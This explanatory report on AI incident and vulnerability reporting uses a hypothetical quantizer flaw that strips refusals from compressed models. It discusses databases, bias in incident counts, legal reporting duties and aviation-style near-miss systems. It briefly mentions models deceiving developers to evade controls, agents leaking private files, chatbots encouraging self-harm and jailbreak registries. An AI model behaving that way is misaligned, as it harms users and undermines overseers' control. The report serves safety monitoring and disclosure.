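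A near miss could qualify only if something outside the system prevented the harm. If a housemate smelled the gas and opened the windows in time, editors could record an incident. If a screening model blocked the recipe, they probably would not, because a built-in safeguard worked as intended. The second case may still be useful to the maintainers, since the same compressed model could be running elsewhere without a screening model.

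The flaw fits the OECD's definition of a hazard well, because a model that answers dangerous requests more often could plausibly lead to injury. But the monitor would not find it without a news story. MITRE's form is for incidents, so it is a poor choice at this stage. The reporter could try AIAAIC once the advisory is public, because Longpre and colleagues list hazards and vulnerabilities as within its scope and its form has only ten fields.

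AVID is the best choice. It currently accepts new submissions only as "reports" because, as Majumdar explains, people have not agreed on what an AI vulnerability is. The reporter therefore doesn't have to show that the failure is a vulnerability before submitting it. Under the older scheme in AVID's *Base Classes*, a few bad answers count as an "issue" and a quantitative evaluation counts as a "measurement". The test with 500 paired requests would clearly be a measurement. AVID's software can also import results from two common testing tools.

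Kumar and colleagues' own registry, which covers AI agents, accepts flaws that someone has demonstrated without causing harm, but it excludes ordinary text-only jailbreaks. The quantizer flaw would have a better chance of being accepted if the reporter showed that an agent running the compressed model took an unsafe action, such as sending private files to a stranger.

### Why counts are not rates

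Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, separate three things that affect the number of entries in a database. People may use AI more, each use may become more or less harmful, and a larger or smaller share of the harm may reach the database. As a formula,

$$\text{entries}=E\times h\times r$$

where $E$ is exposure (the number of opportunities for harm), $h$ is harm per exposure and $r$ is the share of harmful events that someone records. In this invented example, a repair makes compressed models safer just as newspapers become interested in them:

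| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Injuries per million requests | 100 | 50 |
| Injuries | 100 | 100 |
| Share recorded | 2% | 6% |
| Database entries | 2 | 6 |

The number of entries triples, but nobody could tell from the entries alone that the same number of people get hurt and that each request is half as dangerous.

News-based databases also contain too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few slow or widespread ones, according to Mengesha and colleagues. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, adds that large, English-speaking AI companies are overrepresented. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, says that public interest in AI increases reporting over time, but that journalists lose interest in failures that have become routine. It suggests that the resulting underreporting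 is probably the much larger effect.

The quantizer flaw would probably be among the least reported. Grok's posts were public and appeared under a famous company's name, and they drew 34 reports for one AIID entry. The compressed models run on private machines, and an injured person may never have heard of quantization. The flaw would injure 1,095 people in a year at the earlier illustration's rate of three a day. If the press covered one case in 500, AIID would gain about two entries, and the news articles behind them would be unlikely to name the library.

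The amount of harm that a single entry represents can also vary widely. Mengesha and colleagues searched AIID for cases in which chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, self-harm among US users. They found two entries for 2024, representing an estimated two harmful conversations, and 12 entries for 2025, representing an estimated 10,014 to 110,025. Six of the 2025 entries described individual people and three described safety tests, so most of the estimate probably came from the other three, which combined many cases.

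Kumar and colleagues show how a database's choice of sources affects how risky agents appear. Of the 487 records in their registry, 184 (38%) involved real harm. Responsible disclosures and research demonstrations account for 285 records, and only five of those involved harm. If curators added another 100 harmless demonstrations, the share would fall to 31%, though agents would be no safer. Leaving out sources can also change the share. Among generative systems in which the agent itself acted, 24% of records involved harm, but this rose to 40% when the ten largest sources were excluded. The researchers therefore warn against using the registry to estimate failure rates.

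Better estimates start with a precise question and a separate measure of exposure. Mengesha and colleagues suggest specifying who is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count and over what period. For the quantizer, one could ask how many conversations lead to an injury each month, among those where a user makes a dangerous request to a model that version 2.4 compressed. Since most of these models run privately, experts might disagree about the exposure by a factor of more than 100, in which case Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate.

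News databases are still useful for finding examples and establishing a minimum number of incidents. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* uses the OECD's monitor cautiously, to track how media attention shifts between subjects such as child safety and cyberattacks.

### Legal duties to report

Official reports could eventually fill some of these gaps, because a company must file them whether or not a journalist notices. The main duties apply to a small number of companies and serious events:

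| Rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Death or serious harm, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Similar harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 2 for critical infrastructure | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
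| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Catastrophic harm, certain security breaches and losses of control that injure someone, or dangerous deception by a model | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | California Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Similar safety incidents | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

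The Article 73 deadlines come from the act as the EU adopted it in 2024. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying rules for high-risk systems, so a provider should check which dates now apply to its product. The duty in Article 55 is mandatory, although the general-purpose code is voluntary. California's law took effect in January 2026. New York's takes effect in January 2027, so as of December 2026 it does not yet require reports.

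The public will see little of what companies file. Mengesha and colleagues point out that reports under the two EU articles go to different authorities, and no rule requires anyone to combine or publish them. California exempts the reports from public-records requests, though the state will publish anonymized annual summaries from 2027. Confidentiality may encourage companies to include technical details they would leave out of a public statement, but it also means the maintainers of a faulty library might never learn that their code contributed to an injury.

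The EU's definition of a serious incident requires an incident or malfunction that has led to one of the listed harms, so a tooling flaw will rarely qualify before it causes harm. The quantizer's ten-point drop in refusals, for example, is only a risk. Article 20 of the act could apply sooner, because it requires a provider that learns its high-risk system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights to investigate and inform the authorities. A company selling a high-risk medical assistant built on the faulty model might therefore have to report the risk before any patient is hurt. The volunteers who maintain the quantizer would not have to, because they provide neither the assistant nor the model.

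SB 53 requires developers to report one kind of incident even if no one is injured. A developer must report a model that deceives it to evade the developer's controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. If a training bug caused the deception, the developer would have to report the behavior, but not every bug that might cause it. Anthropic's accidental scoring of its models' reasoning would not meet this requirement by itself. Grok's posts would not meet California's definition of a reportable incident either, because it does not cover hate speech without catastrophic harm or a loss of control.

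These thresholds limit the number of trivial reports, but they leave most alignment flaws to voluntary databases. TIME observes that only the most serious incidents meet the EU and California thresholds. Providers' monitoring duties under the EU act and its code could also reveal smaller problems. Mengesha and colleagues note that neither document specifies how to analyze the results, so two companies could see the same loss of refusals and reach different conclusions.

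### Near misses in aviation

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System accepts confidential reports of safety problems from pilots, controllers and others, removes identifying details and publishes what they describe. US regulators generally waive the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it promptly. The system lets other crews learn about a confusing runway sign or a faulty procedure before it causes an accident.

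The AI Incident Database also uses aviation as a model. It reports that deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970 and attributes this partly to the industry's continual study of its own failures. Better aircraft, training and air traffic control also contributed, so AI developers should not expect incident reports alone to produce a similar improvement.

The equivalent for a quantizer would be a report from a maintainer who discovers, just before a release, that a new default removes refusals. AIID would not normally count this as an incident because the mistake never left testing. A public post about the mistake could help maintainers of other quantizers check their own defaults, but a developer who fears blame may fix the code and say nothing. Only three of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed allow anonymous reports: AIID, CERT/CC and Anthropic's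 program.

Voluntary reporting can be incomplete even when it is confidential. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), which combines aviation accident records from several countries, cites interviews in which pilots in Greece gave fear of blame and career damage as reasons not to report. It also cites research finding that voluntary reports in US commercial aviation tended to follow accidents. A rise in reports may therefore mean that people have become more worried, not that flying has become more dangerous. Kumar and colleagues note NASA's warning that its reports cannot be used to determine how often a problem occurs.

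Even formal investigations do not always lead to a published final report. FlightFinder cites an official count in which only 57% of 269 commercial aviation accidents from 2018 to 2023 had one. AI has far fewer trained investigators than aviation and no wreckage to examine. A near-miss reporting system would work better if reporters saved the model file, prompt and settings immediately, before an update replaced them.

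### Linking flaws to incidents

Linking the quantizer's advisory to the entries for any injuries would let maintainers see how much harm the flaw had done and help investigators recognize a cause they had seen before.

FLARE-AI, the reporting website described earlier, tries to link a flaw to its harm when the flaw is first reported. It asks whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone could use it maliciously. Zhu and colleagues explain that one report can go to both AIID and AVID. But if the harm happens months after the flaw report, someone still has to notice the connection.

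AIID could record some of these connections with its existing fields. Atherton and McGregor allow editors to list named products and relevant infrastructure among the systems involved in an incident, so an editor could add the quantization library. The library's page would then show every incident it appeared in. Editors may add it only if a source establishes its role, so the link depends on someone publishing the technical cause. Atherton and McGregor also warn that listing two names in the same incident does not prove a relationship between them.

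McGregor, Paeth and Lam introduced AIID's term "variants" for separate incidents that involve the same AI system and have similar causes and harms. If version 2.4 of the tool damaged two different chat models and each model injured someone, the incidents would not be variants because they would share a tool but not an AI system. Editors could mark them as related incidents instead.

Investigators can also blame a known flaw too quickly. In the reporter's test, the compressed copy answered 70 dangerous requests. The original had refused 55 of them and answered the other 15. If an injury were equally likely after each answer, about 79% of the injuries would follow a request that the original had refused. The rest might have happened without the quantizer. An investigator should therefore confirm that the person's file came from version 2.4, then send the person's request to both models several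 times. If the original refuses all ten times and the copy answers nine times out of ten, the link is strong. If both usually answer, the investigator should record the incident in the database without counting it toward the quantizer's total.

Each link should describe this evidence, since later researchers may otherwise treat a guess as a finding. Kumar and colleagues take a similar approach in their registry, supporting each record with a quotation from a source and marking missing information as unknown. They record a later attack separately from the flaw it exploits if the attack has its own source and raises its own question of harm. The same rule would suit the quantizer, with one record for the faulty default and another for each injury that someone can trace to it.
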